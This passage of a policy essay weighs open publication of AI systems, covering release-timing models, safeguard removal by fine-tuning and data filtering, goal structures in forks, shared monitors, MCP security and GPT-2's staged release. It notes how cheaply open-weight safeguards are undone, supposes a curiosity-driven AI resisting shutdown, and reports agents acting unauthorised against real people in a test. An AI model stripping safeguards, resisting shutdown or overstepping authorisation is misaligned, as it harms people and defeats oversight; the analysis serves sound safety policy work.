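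A developer can publish most safety methods, goals and test results without releasing a working system, so the arguments for sharing them don't carry over to a model's weights. If anything, Bostrom's worry applies more to weights than to source code. He assumed that unequal computing power and data would still separate developers who shared their code, but someone who downloads weights also gets the product of another developer's computing power and data.

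### Starting open and closing later

Because the danger comes late, a developer might publish freely now and stop when AI approaches the critical level. Bostrom thought this could work if that level is far off, since anything released today would probably have spread by then anyway.

However, if a developer can stop sharing its work later, its openness now is not a credible promise to share advanced AI. That weakens a main reason for openness, which was the hope of preventing a monopoly. Rivals who don't trust the promise will keep racing to develop advanced AI themselves.

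Closing development later may also be difficult, because early openness can become a lasting norm or developers may make commitments they cannot easily abandon. Bostrom saw some good in this, because rivals who are sure the winner will share have less reason to put speed before safety. But a promise firm enough to reassure them will also be hard to break if developers later find a danger in testing. He added in a note that if going from closed to open is easier than going back, a developer that starts open gives up a valuable option. This is clearest for model weights, because nobody can reverse their release.

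### Motives before capability

The order in which researchers make and publish their discoveries matters too. If AGI learns roughly as the human brain does, it will need a learning method, which builds up knowledge of the world, and a set of built-in drives, which determine its goals, much as hunger, pain and the wish for company do in people. Understanding the learning method may do very little to explain how to design the drives. If researchers publish the method first, many people will be able to build a capable system before anyone knows how to make it trustworthy.

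Leaving out the drives would not solve the problem, because a system needs goals to invent things or carry out long plans. Goals that sound harmless can also turn out badly. For example, a machine motivated only by curiosity has a reason to stop people from cutting off its supply of new things to learn. Some owners would also run an untrustworthy system because it earned them money.

A new AI method attracts little attention until it clearly beats the old ones, and by then most of the research may be over. Engineers could quickly switch the chips and programming tools now used for language models to the new method. The time between the first obvious trouble and serious danger might be a couple of years or less, less than California needed to pass SB 53. This is a reason to doubt the optimists' view that AGI will develop gradually, so people can deal with problems as they appear.

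This argument is strongest against publishing the source code of a new kind of AI, such as the one Goertzel is trying to build. Goertzel and Pitt wanted ethical theory to develop alongside AGI, but this argument implies that the work on motives should be well ahead before anyone publishes the rest. The argument is weaker for language models, because their developers worked out many of today's methods for shaping behaviour by experimenting on capable models. If brain-like AI also requires such experiments, researchers can't finish the work on motives before building capable systems, but they could still do the experiments before publishing.

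### When is waiting worth the cost?

A simple model shows how the value of testing depends on what other developers do. It has five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the software is dangerous.
- *q* is the chance that one period of testing reveals the danger, if there is one.
- *r* is the chance that others publish an equivalent anyway.
- *H* is the harm that dangerous software would do.
- *b* is the benefit that people lose while the developer waits.

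Waiting prevents the harm only if the software is dangerous, the test reveals it and nobody else publishes an equivalent. The chance of all three is *p* × *q* × (1 − *r*), if they are independent. On average, then, waiting is the better choice if

*p q* (1 − *r*) *H* > *b*.

The formula leaves out false alarms and assumes that the developer withholds anything that fails the test. The table below uses invented numbers, with *p* = 0.02 and *H* = 1,000 throughout.

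| Case | *q* | *r* | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, even chance of an equivalent | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | Wait |
| Others will probably publish | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4 | Publish |
| Weak test | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Publish |
| Two periods, with much better tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9 | 8 | Wait |
| Two periods, but rivals catch up | 0.9 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 8 | Publish |
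| A rule makes everyone wait | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10.8 | 4 | Wait |

"Publish" in the table means only that publishing now is better than waiting for the test and then publishing if it finds nothing. The software may still be dangerous. In the weak-test case, the developer gains little by waiting because the test would probably miss any danger. But publishing adds an expected harm of 10 (0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000), so the developer should publish only if the release brings more than 10 in total benefit. A clean result from the weak test would lower the chance of danger only from 2 per cent to 1.6 per cent, while a clean result from the better test would lower it to 0.8 per cent.

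Waiting longer helps if testers use the time to develop better methods, as in the fourth case. If they only repeat a weak test, the benefits lost to the delay grow faster than the risk falls. A longer wait also gives rivals more time to publish something equivalent, which can cancel the gain, as in the fifth case.

The factor (1 − *r*) represents what policy specialists call marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes a broad consensus that open models should be assessed this way. The value of *r* depends heavily on the length of the wait. Because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, *r* for a frontier model may be low over one month and high over a year. For a model no better than those already public, *r* is close to 1, so waiting achieves little.

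The last case in the table matters most for regulation. Each developer can justify not waiting by predicting that the others will publish anyway, and if they all publish for that reason, their prediction comes true. A rule that binds all of them lowers *r* and makes testing worthwhile for everyone. Once an equivalent system has been openly released, *r* is 1 and no such rule can help with that capability. As in Collingridge's dilemma, a regulator therefore gains most by acting before the first release, when it knows least.

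The answer also depends on what the developer wants to publish. A tool for testing models has a small *p* and a small *H*, so there is seldom much reason to delay it. Agent frameworks are harder to assess, because tests cover only current models, and someone may connect the framework to a much stronger one next year.

### Whom does waiting delay?

The model treats everyone outside the developer's laboratory alike. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates attackers from defenders, and sophisticated attackers from casual ones. Withholding an AI model delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. In the paper's starting example, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, for instance through theft or a foreign release, while ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years, so withholding delays the defenders more. Casual attackers, however,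 have hardly any other source, so open release gives them almost the full benefit of the AI model.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, early access for selected defenders followed by open release in 31.3 per cent, permanently controlled access in 18.3 per cent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. Controlled access came out best in only 2.5 per cent of the combinations with the least casual misuse, but in 38.2 per cent of those with the most. These shares are not probabilities, and they changed a good deal when he widened or narrowed the ranges of his assumptions. They still show that fast-moving attackers are not enough to justify open release, because the amount of casual misuse can change which policy comes out best.

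Waiting can also give people time to protect themselves. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between an attacker and a defender over software flaws. The attacker only has to find and exploit a flaw, while the defender has to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Giving both sides a new AI model at once preserves the attacker's advantage of having fewer steps, and withholding it from both doesn't help the defender either. The defender does best by getting the AI model first. The size of the benefit is uncertain because a panel of language models estimated what each side could do. In one real case, Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

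A head start helps only if defenders finish patching before attackers find a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, so a one-year head start has only an 11 per cent chance of working. A regulator that grants defenders early access should therefore check whether they have installed their patches, rather than relying on a fixed period.

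### The unilateralist's curse

The argument so far assumes that a single developer decides whether to wait. When several developers have equivalent software, the most optimistic one determines whether it is released, even if the others would wait. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many releases even if every developer cares only about the common good.

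In a model of the unilateralist's curse, each developer estimates the value of an action, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer wrongly judges the action worthwhile about 16 per cent of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one does so is about half, and with ten it is 82 per cent. This can happen even if no developer is reckless or biased. The curse is worse when the action is irreversible, as when Thomas Austin imported a couple of dozen European rabbits into Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm.

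A developer who knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it. If everyone else with the same software has kept it private, they may have seen a danger that the developer missed. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* calculates the effect of this correction for people deciding whether to publish a risky paper. If fifteen people are each right 75 per cent of the time and follow their own judgement, somebody will almost certainly publish a harmful paper. If each allows for the others' silence, the chance is about 43 per cent according to the study's formulas. A majority vote would reduce it to less than 2 per cent.

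Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, raises a serious objection to deferring to the group, because most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that the vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects. The second reply applies well to AI, because the public bears much of the risk of a release and has no part in the decision.

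Scientists have agreed to pause research before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. Krakovna proposed that leading AI companies agree on guidelines about what to publish, but noted that outsiders would struggle to check whether a company was following them.

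Law is a stronger remedy because it moves the decision from the most optimistic developer to an authority that answers to everyone affected. But it works fully only within one country. Bostrom and colleagues observe that national laws recreate the problem among states, since the government most optimistic about a technology is the most likely to permit it. A treaty could prevent that, but if it needs every country's signature, the government most pessimistic about the treaty can block it.

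## Do published goal structures and self-monitoring survive copying?

Testing before release would matter less if every copy of a system kept the original's good aims and self-monitoring. Goertzel and Pitt hoped to build lasting aims into OpenCog, though they thought no method could guarantee an AGI's good behaviour.

### Goals written in code

Goertzel and Pitt argued that people don't have goals in any exact sense, because they drop goals, pursue several that conflict, and are sometimes wrong about which ones they are pursuing. They thought engineers could give an AGI more precise goals, specified in a separate part of the program that directs much of what the AGI does.

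Engineers would give the system one or a few top goals, and it would derive subgoals from them, perhaps with help from teachers or programmers. A household robot whose top goal was to keep the family safe might derive the subgoal of testing the smoke alarm. Much of the system's activity would serve these goals. The rest could be spontaneous, as long as the system checked that it was unlikely to harm the goals.

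The top goals should also be stable. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to embed each goal in a network of related concepts, rather than store it as a single number that has to stay above some threshold. "Keep the family safe" would be linked to everything the system knew about injury, fire and medicine, and these links would give the goal its meaning. They would also make it harder to remove, because the surrounding concepts might still steer behaviour in much the same direction after someone deleted the goal. Goertzel and Pitt added that how well this works may depend on the system's architecture.

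An AGI that understands its own source code might repeatedly rewrite it to become more intelligent. Goertzel and Pitt wanted such a system to have a built-in motivation to consult people and other AGIs about these changes. Consulting them would slow the system's improvement but make it less likely to go wrong suddenly. They also hoped that AGIs with similar ethics would correct any that went wrong, which is easier if they can read one another's knowledge. OpenCog stored only some of its knowledge in a readable form, and its developers hadn't yet built the planned tool for translating one system's thoughts for another.

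The table shows what an inspector could learn from each part and what someone could do to that part in a fork. A fork is a copy of published software that others develop independently.

| Part of the design | What an inspector could read | What the owner of a fork could do |
|---|---|---|
| Top goals | The aims the engineers wrote | Replace them |
| Subgoals | How the system got from a top goal to a particular action | Keep the method but start from other goals |
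| Concept network | What the system takes a goal such as "safety" to mean | Start with an empty network and teach it something else |
| Consultation | Whether a change to the system needs outside advice, and who gave it | Delete the requirement, or act as the adviser |
| Checks by other AGIs | Whether other systems can examine this one | Run it alone |

Published source code would show the starting goals and the rule about consultation. Subgoals and the concept network develop as a system runs and learns, so an inspector would need that particular system's memory to read them.

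Even reading a system's entire published goal structure wouldn't settle how it will behave. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that an AGI may not pursue the goals in its goal system, because other processes may interfere. OpenCog was designed to have such processes, including spontaneous activity and implicit goals, which were habits that formed as it ran and that no engineer had written down. A regulator would still have to test the system, though the written goals could help in deciding what to test.

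### What a fork keeps

These protections mainly guard against accidents, such as a system's aims drifting as it learns. The owner of a fork can edit its files directly. A goal embedded in a network of concepts may survive the deletion of a single entry, but not a complete wipe of the memory. A clearly labelled goal system may even make sabotage easier, because an engineer can see which lines to change.

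The owner of a fork need not be malicious. Goertzel and Pitt imagined one team using OpenCog to build an "AGI Nanny", which would police the world and prevent anyone from creating advanced AGI too soon. Another team uses its own fork of the same code to launch a rapidly self-improving AGI as fast as it can. Both teams would have the same goal machinery but would give it opposite aims.

Readable goals would still help a regulator in two ways. Users with no reason to change the goals would probably leave them alone, so an honest hospital or school would keep the original protections. An inspector with the original code could also compare it with a fork line by line and see whether the owner had deleted the consultation rule. A court might treat such a deletion as evidence of negligence or intent. But the inspector would first have to get hold of the fork, which its owner may be running on a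 private computer.

### Aims that nobody wrote down

Today's language models have no comparable lines of code that state their goals. Whatever aims a model has come from its training and are spread across its weights. Its developer can publish a description of how it should behave, but that description doesn't control the model the way a readable goal module would. As Goertzel points out, people have to infer such a model's goals from its behaviour.

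People can remove these safeguards even though there is no line of code to delete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites the explanation that safety training often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses a model's dangerous abilities without eliminating them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with extra defences, and found that every one could lose its safeguards while keeping most of its general ability. Filters that run alongside a model offer even less protection, because users can switch them off.

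Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore make the model less safe without knowing it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so defenders can only make removing it more laborious. It also finds that published claims about durability tend to be too optimistic. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (each step is one adjustment of the model's weights), but when other researchers attack such defences, the best last only several hundred. A regulator should therefore not rely on a developer's own durability figure.

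### Leaving the knowledge out

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, they searched the documents for terms associated with dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they dropped every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main collection. A less strict version used a second program to recover harmless flagged documents for the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training.

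The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two test formats, and their unrelated abilities didn't decline. Next, the researchers tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models substantially resisted this training over 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the best of those added safeguards.

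A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool, and no defence in the study withstood a combination of attacks. The models were also small, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a dangerous project. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the tenfold improvement but adds that it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst a model could do after tampering.

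A tenfold increase can still leave the total small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would take less than $100 of computing if suitable data were already available. That condition may matter more than the price of computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology datasets and tests they used had cost their makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

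Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein models, which learn patterns in protein sequences and are useful in biotechnology. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the sequences they had left out. Even for the largest model, restoring the lost performance this way cost between $47 and $79 in computing.

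On one measure, the 3-billion-parameter model needed three to six times as much computing to recover as a model about a fifth of its size. If that trend continues, filtering could be much more durable in the largest models, but the models in this experiment were far smaller.

Filtering also works better for some harms than for others. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning increased the rate of unsafe images by 9.4 percentage points in one image-generating model trained on data with no flagged unsafe images. The study concluded that filtering provides a starting point that later training can erode. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific knowledge, because it comes from a small share of documents, but doesn't reliably prevent propensities that don't depend on such knowledge, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. This difference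 may help explain why their own models held up better.

An AI system's goals are much closer to propensities than to scientific facts. Filtering, the best available method, is therefore least effective at protecting goals, which are what Goertzel and Pitt most wanted to preserve. Someone who downloads a filtered model can still train it to pursue bad aims, although it will know less about certain ways of achieving them.

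Filtering also requires a developer to know before training which knowledge is dangerous. Some knowledge is hard to separate out, as Casper and colleagues note about the skills for attacking and defending computer networks. Filtering is a sensible precaution against known dangers, but it offers little protection against a capability that nobody foresaw.

### A copy cut off from its network

Goertzel now accepts that people might copy a beneficial AGI and replace its goals with selfish or nasty ones. His answer is to make the copy weak. He argues that a copy cut off from Hyperon's shared network would lack the network's constantly updated knowledge and many cooperating programs, and would fall further behind over time.

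In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes enforcing this with what he calls cryptographic laterality, which protects the part of Hyperon that chooses the next step in a chain of reasoning. A logic program usually has many possible next steps, and choosing well among them is the hard part. Hyperon would learn to choose from experience, and Goertzel expects a controller that has learned from many fields to be much better than one that knows a single field.

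The network would divide this controller into secret shares, pieces that reveal nothing useful separately, and spread them over many computers, never storing the whole controller in one place. To share the number 7 among three computers, for example, it could give them 12, −9 and 4, which add up to 7. No two computers could work out the total without the third. When a program needed guidance, a group of computers would calculate the answer together without any of them seeing the whole controller. The program would receive only its next step, such as which source to consult, or an instruction to refuse the task. Riskier tasks would need the agreement of more computers. Routine reasoning would run without this protection, because encryption takes a lot of computation.

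A thief would then have to take over a large group of computers, imitate the controller by studying its answers, or rebuild the whole network. Goertzel's aim comes down to a simple condition:

*F* < *θ* < *W*

Here *W* is what the whole network can do, *F* is the most that an attacker with a given budget and amount of time could extract from it, and *θ* is the level at which a separate system could cause a catastrophe.

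A copy weaker than the network can still be dangerous, because *θ*, the capability needed to cause a catastrophe, varies from one kind of harm to another, as Goertzel's own worry about bioweapons implies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network's capability *W* is 100 and the copy's capability *F* is 10. If a catastrophe in some field requires 40, the copy is too weak to cause one. If designing a pathogen requires only 8, the copy is dangerous. The danger also grows as the network does. If the network reaches 1,000 and a thief can still extract a tenth of its capability, the copy will have 100 and exceed both thresholds.

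Goertzel lists other weaknesses. Imitation remains possible, an authorised group could misuse the system, and one person might pose as many participants to gain control of a group. A single carelessly kept log file could expose the controller. The protection would also be incomplete at first, because the network has to accumulate experience before the whole is much more capable than its parts, and this is a problem for a case for early release. Goertzel had the idea only about a week before he described it and was just starting on the mathematics.

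Researchers have studied a simpler arrangement for neural models, in which the developer gives users part of a model and keeps the rest on its own servers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, but that how hard it is to reconstruct larger ones is poorly understood. They don't count this arrangement as an open-weight release, since users can't run the full model on their own. By the same standard, Goertzel's network would be only partly open, because anyone could download the code but not the part that made it powerful.

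This would restore some of the control that open release gives up, because the network could refuse a dangerous request or update its controller for everyone. But the network's members would have that control, and a government would have to persuade or compel enough of them to use it. Secrecy would also undermine one of Hyperon's main attractions for a regulator, its readable reasoning. Inspectors might see which step the controller chose, but nobody would have a complete, readable copy of the controller, so inspectors would have to rely on the records, cryptographic proofs and human review that Goertzel proposes.

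### One flaw in many copies

Safety code can also cause problems when people copy it faithfully. Tse and colleagues warn that if many applications depend on a few base models, a single unresolved flaw can make all those applications fail together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies each write their own program for monitoring an AI system, and each program has a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw. On average five will be flawed, and it is extremely unlikely that all 100 will be. If the companies instead all use one published monitor, and wide review has reduced its chance of a serious flaw to 2 per cent, the average number of flawed monitors falls to two, but there is a 2 per cent chance that all 100 will be flawed. Sharing is better if the failures are small and separate, but it may be worse if society could cope with five failures and not with a hundred at once.

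Flaws in self-monitoring are especially hard to notice. If companies share a monitor that doesn't record a certain kind of action, all their records will look clean, and an auditor won't find the flaw by comparing them. Checks by other AGIs may fail for the same reason. Goertzel and Pitt compared a network of AGIs to Bitcoin, which stays healthy as long as most of its computers behave as its designers intended. That works when a few members go wrong independently, but not when most have inherited the same mistake.

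A regulator who learns of a flaw may be able to trace some of the affected models. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights alone, though these work only on copies that investigators can obtain. Owners of the other copies have to hear about any correction and install it themselves. If they don't, they may be worse off, because attackers can use a published correction to find the flaw.

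## Does early publication create standards and norms that later rules can use?

Goertzel and Pitt expected good practice to spread along with published code. OpenCog attracted too few users to test that idea, but other published AI tools have a great many. If one of them becomes a common standard, a government can base rules on it instead of writing them from scratch.

### From free tool to legal standard

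A published tool can end up in law in four steps.

1. Developers adopt the tool because it is free and saves them work.
2. Other people build products that depend on it, which makes it more useful to the next developer.
3. A standards body or neutral foundation takes over the specification, the document that sets out how the tool must work. Competitors can then rely on it without depending on its inventor.
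4. A law, a regulator or a government buyer refers to it.

A law that requires "adequate security" leaves companies and courts to argue about what is adequate. If the law refers to a published standard instead, engineers can follow it and inspectors can check whether they did. Firms that already follow the standard also have less reason to oppose the law.

The same process can lock in a bad standard. Economists call it path dependence when an early choice constrains later ones because people have invested in it, even if something better exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company connects its AI system to 50 other programs. Making the connections secure from the start would have cost an extra $200 each, or $10,000 in total. Rebuilding them later costs $2,000 each, or $100,000. The rebuild would save the company $60,000 in expected losses from break-ins and save its customers another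 $90,000. The total benefit exceeds the cost, but the company itself would lose $40,000, so it leaves the connections as they are. A regulator can order the change, but the company will resist, which it would have had little reason to do at the start. The company also can't switch alone if the programs at the other end still use the old standard.

Collingridge's point about entrenchment applies to standards too, and entrenchment can also favour safety. A secure standard that comes first is as hard to displace as an insecure one, so there is good reason to publish safety tools early.

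### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common format for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The owner of a customer database, for example, can set up an MCP server, a program that lists the requests an application may make and carries them out. Any AI application that supports MCP can then use the database without its own custom connection.

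Developers adopted the Model Context Protocol quickly. After one year, its programming kits had 97 million downloads a month, according to the project's own blog (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads above 400 million. Downloads exaggerate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but support from Anthropic's main rivals is strong evidence of adoption.

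In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) names Block and OpenAI as the fund's other founders, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business as supporters. MCP had completed the first three steps in thirteen months.

MCP's security developed more slowly. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the protocol was originally designed for a single AI application connecting to a program on the same computer, where there is little need to check who is making a request. That need grew when people began putting MCP servers on the internet. Dhamsania (2026) traces what followed through the protocol's five versions in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*.

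| Version | What the specification provided |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication, meaning proof of who is connecting |
| March 2025 | Authorisation through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password |
| June 2025 | Measures to stop a malicious server from obtaining access meant for another service |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for applications to register with a server, alongside the old one |
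| July 2026 | Formal notice that developers should stop using the old way of registering |

Many server owners have not adopted OAuth. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the internet. About 41 per cent required no authentication to use their tools, 29 per cent relied on fixed keys or tokens, and 30 per cent used OAuth. The study appeared in May 2026, fourteen months after OAuth entered the specification. Most of the unprotected servers the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records by mistake.

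The researchers fully tested 119 of the servers that did use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. They chose only servers that let applications register automatically, so the result may not hold for the others. Flaws in automatic registration, which is the old method in the table, affected 96.6 per cent of the servers tested. By November 2025, about a year after the protocol's launch, its maintainers already preferred a different method. They kept the old one mainly so that existing software would keep working, which is an example of path dependence.

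Openness did help outsiders find these problems. Because the specification is public, Zhou and colleagues could write a program that recognised MCP servers, and then report the flaws to the servers' owners. A regulator could do the same. But a better specification doesn't repair a server that its owner never updates. According to TechInformed, the protocol cannot enforce consent, privacy or tool safety, so these are left to the people who build with it.

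If the companies behind the most popular AI applications, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, all blocked connections to servers without authentication, most server owners would have a strong reason to add it. A law could require those few companies to do this, though people who run an open-source agent such as OpenClaw could still remove the check from their own copies. A regulator would have this power mostly because users are concentrated in a few companies' products. The open protocol would help by letting one technical rule apply to all of them.

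Releasing MCP also differs from releasing a model's weights, because MCP contains no model and its maintainers can replace it in stages. Like agent frameworks, it is risky mainly because it gives every model that supports it access to more tools.

### How far official standards have got

US agencies already write guidance around MCP. The National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the "de facto standard" for communication among AI-driven services. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the agency warns that adoption has outpaced safeguards. The agency published this guidance eighteen months after MCP's launch, so its advice on secure design came too late for the many servers already running.

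The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government and industry, is working more broadly on AI agents. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, lists three aims: industry-led standards, research on agents' security and identity, and support for community-led open-source protocols.

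That month, NIST also asked for comments on a project about how organisations can identify AI agents and control what they have access to. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, list MCP first among the standards they are considering. However, they plan to produce a practice guide with worked examples, not a rule. They also limit the first stage to agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which are probably the ones a safety regulator would worry about most. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, still invites comments. (NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI.)

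Much of NIST's work relies on standards older than today's AI agents. MCP borrowed OAuth, which developers already used for ordinary websites and apps. In a blog post about agents, NIST observed that many of their identity problems are decades old and urged developers to build on existing standards. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for cases where an agent oversteps its instructions, draws on NIST's own cybersecurity frameworks. Published standards do help officials, but the ones they trust most have had years of use and review. This only weakly supports publishing an AI tool before anyone has worked out its security.

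The fourth step, in which binding rules refer to the tool, has been predicted but has not happened yet. Pillsbury, another law firm, expects NIST's agent standards to influence government purchasing and the supervision of companies. In November 2026, NIST was still collecting comments on a draft list of terms for attacks on agents, which it hopes will inform other standards (NIST, 2026).

MCP has probably made NIST's task simpler, since five incompatible protocols would have given it five sets of weaknesses to consider. But companies could also have agreed on a common protocol with authentication before launch, though this would have taken longer. MCP's popularity doesn't show that early publication made regulation easier. To show that, one would need a rule that passed sooner, or cost companies less to follow, than a similar rule in a field without a common tool.

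### Inspect, a published testing tool

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. When announcing the release, the UK government said it hoped for a "consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". Testers can use Inspect to set up multi-step tasks, run them on different models, score the results and keep detailed logs. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests.

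Several organisations that governments and AI companies turn to for safety testing have adopted Inspect. AISI says Apollo Research tried it for three months, then dropped its own testing framework because Inspect had features that would have taken months to build. A member of METR's staff called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. More than 240 people have contributed code, and other government institutions, which AISI doesn't name, also use it.

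AISI has chosen to use Inspect for many of its official tests of leading models, and the OECD's *Inspect* page lists the software in an international catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Neither the choice nor the listing requires developers or anyone else to use it.

Inspect is still better evidence than MCP that publication can help a regulator. Its users produce information that regulators lack, and if two governments use it, one can repeat the other's test to check the result. AISI would have had Inspect without publishing it, but publication added outside contributors and a common format without giving anyone a more capable model. Inspect also works on hosted models, so its success is a reason to publish tests but not the models being tested.

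A new regulator that downloads Inspect gets a head start on measurement, but the software alone doesn't make it a competent tester, and it has to learn containment separately. AISI later published a guide to the rest of its methods, explaining that serious testing also needs safe places to run untrusted code, computing power and a way to audit what testers ask of a model. Even experts can get containment wrong. In one of its own routine cyber tests, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

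A law that refers to Inspect should also allow the tests to change. If it named the current tests, companies could train their models to do well on those tests specifically, and the law would keep an outdated method in use after better ones became available.

### GPT-2 and the norm of holding back

Publication can also create norms about publishing. The best-known attempt to set one began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would publish a much smaller version, the code for generating text with it and a technical paper. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, training code and training data.

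OpenAI feared that people would use the full model for misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It described its decision to withhold the model as an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but wanted to limit how many did so at first and give people in AI more time to discuss the consequences.

In May the company adopted what it called staged release. It would publish increasingly large versions, pausing between them to study the effects, and share the biggest ones early with selected researchers. A version with about 355 million parameters came out that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

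Critics responded at once. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that society has to restrict physically destructive technologies, but can defend itself against deceptive ones by learning about them. His example was Photoshop, which does little harm because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. He also thought that others would reproduce any discovery within years or months, and that GPT-2's text wasn't good enough to misuse directly. He suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date if it wanted a delay. EFF, the digital rights group, took no side on whether to withhold the model, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that researchers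 had to consider how their releases could be misused.

Zhang was right that others could reproduce the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, but it knew of no public release of a model that size. The company Hugging Face and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had explicitly adopted similar staged approaches. One independent developer who had tried to copy GPT-2 kept his version private after discussing the matter with others. In *Addendum* he reasoned that even a poor copy could save someone else much of the computing needed to build a better one.

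For about six months, most people who could reproduce a model and publish it chose not to publish. So even without a law, a norm can lower *r*, the chance in the earlier model of waiting that others publish an equivalent anyway. The effect didn't last, because by November other developers had released larger models.

OpenAI and its partners used the time to study GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the next largest, OpenAI became more willing to release it. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low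 to rely on the detector alone.

OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It had no way to watch what people did with the published versions on their own computers. Staged release gives a developer more chances to stop, but each stage is irreversible, and the smaller models may not show what the largest can do.

OpenAI abandoned this form of release with its next major model, GPT-3, which it offered in 2020 only as a hosted service. OpenAI (2024) said it did so because the income would pay for research and because it could respond to misuse after release. It gave the example of state-backed hackers whose use of its models it had detected and disrupted with Microsoft.

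Staged release partly survived in other forms, such as Z.AI's gradual release of GLM-5.3. But it is voluntary, and a developer can drop it when a competitor moves faster.

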